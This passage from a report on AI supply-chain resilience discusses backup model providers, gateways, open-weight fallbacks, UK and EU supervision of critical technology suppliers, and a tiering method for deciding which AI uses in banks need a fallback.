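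Slack reports that using more models improved quality by about 10% on complex reasoning tasks and cut delays by about 67% on short ones. A second cloud can therefore be worthwhile even if the first never fails. But the two clouds report errors differently, so Slack had to write software to translate between them. It also had to combine their monitoring and billing data, and its engineers now have to know how to fix problems on both.

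Slack gives no example of the new system handling a cloud-wide outage. The rest of Slack has also long relied on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon's outage in October 2025 disrupted it. If an outage keeps people from opening Slack, a backup model at Google is little use to them.

The protection a gateway offers depends on the services behind it. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers at the company Padiso have described reaching Claude through Amazon, through Google and directly from Anthropic. If Anthropic's own service fails, the copies on Amazon and Google may still work. But all three routes lead to the same model, so they would not have helped when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere. To guard against such a withdrawal, the gateway needs a model from another developer, preferably hosted in a different data centre.

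The gateway can fail, as Cloudflare's did in June 2025, or expose its users' keys, as LiteLLM did in March 2026. An organisation can reduce these risks by keeping a direct connection to its backup, with separate keys, for when the gateway is down.

### How many organisations have a working backup?

Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Messer's figure, that 81% of enterprises use three or more families of models, seems to offer only limited support for this, because it can include companies without backups. A company might use one family for programming, another for customer service and a third for searching documents, with no backup for any of them.

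Other evidence suggests that switching is harder than these claims imply. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium surveyed their professional contacts and concluded that firms had few alternatives for models and computing power. The survey was informal, and respondents may have meant that few suppliers were equally good, in which case a weaker backup might still be available.

Banks in particular can't add a provider during an outage. According to Hudson, a bank has to finish its security and supplier checks before it can test a new model on its internal tasks. Many models are available only from companies the bank has no contract with.

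Nobody seems to have surveyed how many firms have successfully switched their critical work to a backup. If half of the 81% had set up a backup for that work, and half of those had tested it in the past year, only about 20% of enterprises would have a recently tested backup. Both halves are guesses, but they show that most enterprises could be using several models even if few were able to switch critical work between them. Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers, which suggests that they do not expect backups to prevent most of the damage.

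A firm can find out where it stands by cutting off its main provider for an hour on a quiet day.

### An open-weight model kept ready

An open-weight model can be one of the backups behind a gateway. It can also handle requests that closed models refuse, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face's staff in July 2026. A second closed model might have refused as well.

The organisation has to download the model before needing it. A compressed copy of Amazon's Ergo is 550 gigabytes, which would take at least 73 minutes to download even at a full gigabit per second.

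Sending a small share of everyday requests, perhaps 2%, to the open-weight model would show whether it mishandles instructions written for the main model. The gateway should run on machines that the main provider's failure cannot affect, or requests may never reach the local server.

Running the model at a hosting company is cheaper for most organisations, and still protects them if the original provider withdraws its own model.

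### Financial supervision of shared suppliers

Each of these arrangements protects the organisation that pays for it. Financial regulators are more concerned about many firms depending on the same supplier.

The European Systemic Risk Board is the EU body that watches for dangers to the whole financial system. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, its scientific advisers Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) ranked the features of AI that could make a financial crisis more likely or more severe. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, the concentration of providers second, and the widespread use of similar models third. The order reflects their judgement, since nobody has data on a financial crisis caused by AI.

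They also point out that a failure outside finance could become a financial crisis. If an AI system running a power grid or phone network failed, people might be unable to make digital payments, and even a bank with its own model and several backups would be in trouble.

Their proposals include higher capital requirements, better-resourced supervisors, and rules that make AI providers bear some of the losses they cause. Capital helps a bank survive a loss but doesn't give it a working model. Making providers bear losses would encourage them to prevent failures, but a provider can't pay more than it has.

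The Bank of England's *Financial stability in focus*, published in April 2025, warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend to the wrong people. Some households and businesses might also lose access to services. Three months later Tom Mutton, a Bank official, asked how far firms were "locked into those sorts of vendors" (Seers and Hersey, 2025, *Bank of England sounds warning over concentration in AI-related services*). At the consortium's February 2026 meeting, members told the Bank that AI agents at different firms could fail together even if they used different models, because they might depend on the same systems or be open to the same attacks.

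Britain and the EU can both supervise shared suppliers directly. Under Britain's critical third party regime, financial regulators recommend a company and the Treasury decides whether to designate it. Regulators can then demand information from the company, assess how well it could recover from a failure, and make and enforce rules for it. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the law sets no limit on the number of designations and more may follow. The four companies designated in July 2026 (Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) were still the only ones named in the official announcements. HM Treasury (2024) expected each decision to take about six months, so an AI developer recommended in December 2026 might not come under supervision until June 2027.

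The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their systems and keep a register of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities used these registers to choose the first critical suppliers. They designated 19 companies on 18 November 2025. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, these include Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms.

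Cloudflare was not among them, and its worst outage of the year was that same day. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that some companies left off the list arguably qualify. The law firm adds that supervisors may be able to examine a designated company's suppliers by reviewing how it subcontracts work. Supervisors might therefore learn something about an AI developer whose models a designated cloud company resells.

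Neither Britain nor the EU had designated Anthropic or OpenAI by early December 2026. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, EU officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that some AI companies had expressed interest in joining but that officials had set no timetable.

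Regulators could learn things that customers cannot. They could ask Anthropic how much of its work depends on SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, and whether it could manage without them. They could also ask each provider how much spare capacity it keeps for a rival's customers. These questions are worthwhile because suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker (2026), *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*.

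Supervision has practical limits. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the EU authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors. That is fewer than two for each designated company, although national authorities also lend staff. The lead supervisor can inspect a supplier and issue recommendations, with fines in some circumstances. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies. No European regulator could have stopped the US government's order in June. The regimes cover only services to the financial sector, so a hospital benefits only if a supplier makes the same improvements for all its customers.

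In November 2026 the European Central Bank advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

### Deciding which uses need a backup

An organisation that has mapped its dependencies still has to decide which ones to spend money on. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes a method for financial firms. Shelby starts by observing that most AI rules cover whether a system is accurate, fair and safe. Even when a system meets all three standards, a bank that relies on it can be unable to work if the system stops.

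Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, has firms list every AI system behind each important service, including systems built into purchased software. For each system, they then ask how badly the service would suffer without it and how easily they could replace it. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider in time, and "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced form, for example by using staff or a simpler program. A system that is neither is "irreducible". The answers place each system in one of four tiers.

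| Tier | Importance to the service | Can the firm replace it? | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Tell the board, plan how to leave the provider, and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Yes, or the service can continue in a reduced form | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | No | Monitor it, and make sure that important services do not come to rely on it |
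| 4 | Low | Yes | Ordinary monitoring |

**A drafting assistant** that helps staff write letters belongs in tier 4. Another model could do the job, and staff could write the letters themselves. A second subscription is probably enough, and many firms would not need one. The firm should reconsider if it starts using the assistant for replies that have a legal deadline and cuts the staff who can write them.

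**Fraud screening** is much more important, because a bank that can't screen payments must either stop them or let fraud through. Shelby discusses the similar case of a bank that replaces a fixed set of rules for monitoring transactions with an AI model. The model is in tier 1 if the bank has scrapped the old rules, and in tier 2 if it has kept them up to date.

A bank that keeps its old rules as a fallback also needs enough staff to check the payments they flag. Suppose its model flags 2,000 payments a day as suspicious, the old rules would flag 10,000, and staff can check 2,500. Falling back on the rules would add 7,500 payments to the backlog each day. Shelby calls a fallback like this "fictional" when the bank has not kept the staff or skills it needs. The bank could make the fallback workable by training extra staff or by having the rules flag only the largest and most unusual payments.

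A fraud model can also become less accurate while it keeps running, for instance when criminals change their methods. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure. The bank could test the model each week on 500 recently confirmed frauds. If the model normally catches about 450 but catches only 420 one week, the drop is too large to be chance, and the bank should investigate or switch to the rules. Testing matters as much for a model on the bank's own server as for a rented one.

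**An agent that runs payments** is at least as important, and a second model is a riskier substitute. The first agent may have sent a payment just before it failed, and its replacement might send it again. The bank can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and having the payment system reject any reference that has already been used. A replacement could also interpret an instruction differently, so the bank would have to test it with the same accounts, tools and spending limits. Money sent to the wrong person is hard to recover, so stopping most payments may be safer than letting a weaker model continue.

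Suppose the agent makes 6,000 payments an hour and an employee can make 40. The bank would need 150 employees to replace the agent completely. But if only 500 of those payments are urgent, such as wages and house purchases, 13 employees could make them while the other payments waited. If the bank keeps that many trained staff in reserve, the agent is in tier 2. If it has neither these staff nor a properly tested replacement for the agent, the agent is in tier 1, and the bank should probably not let it run payments alone.

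The method relies on judgement, and Shelby illustrates it with invented examples rather than testing it at real firms. The right tier also depends on the type of failure, so a firm should repeat the method for each type it plans for. For example, a second American provider makes a model replaceable during an ordinary outage, but perhaps not after a US government order.

A firm can also misjudge its position because it doesn't know other firms' plans. If fifty banks all name the same second provider, each can reasonably put its assistant in tier 2, yet the provider may not have the capacity to serve all fifty at once. Shelby acknowledges that a single firm can't see such shared dependencies. A regulator could find this one by collecting the banks' plans and comparing them with the capacity each bank has reserved.
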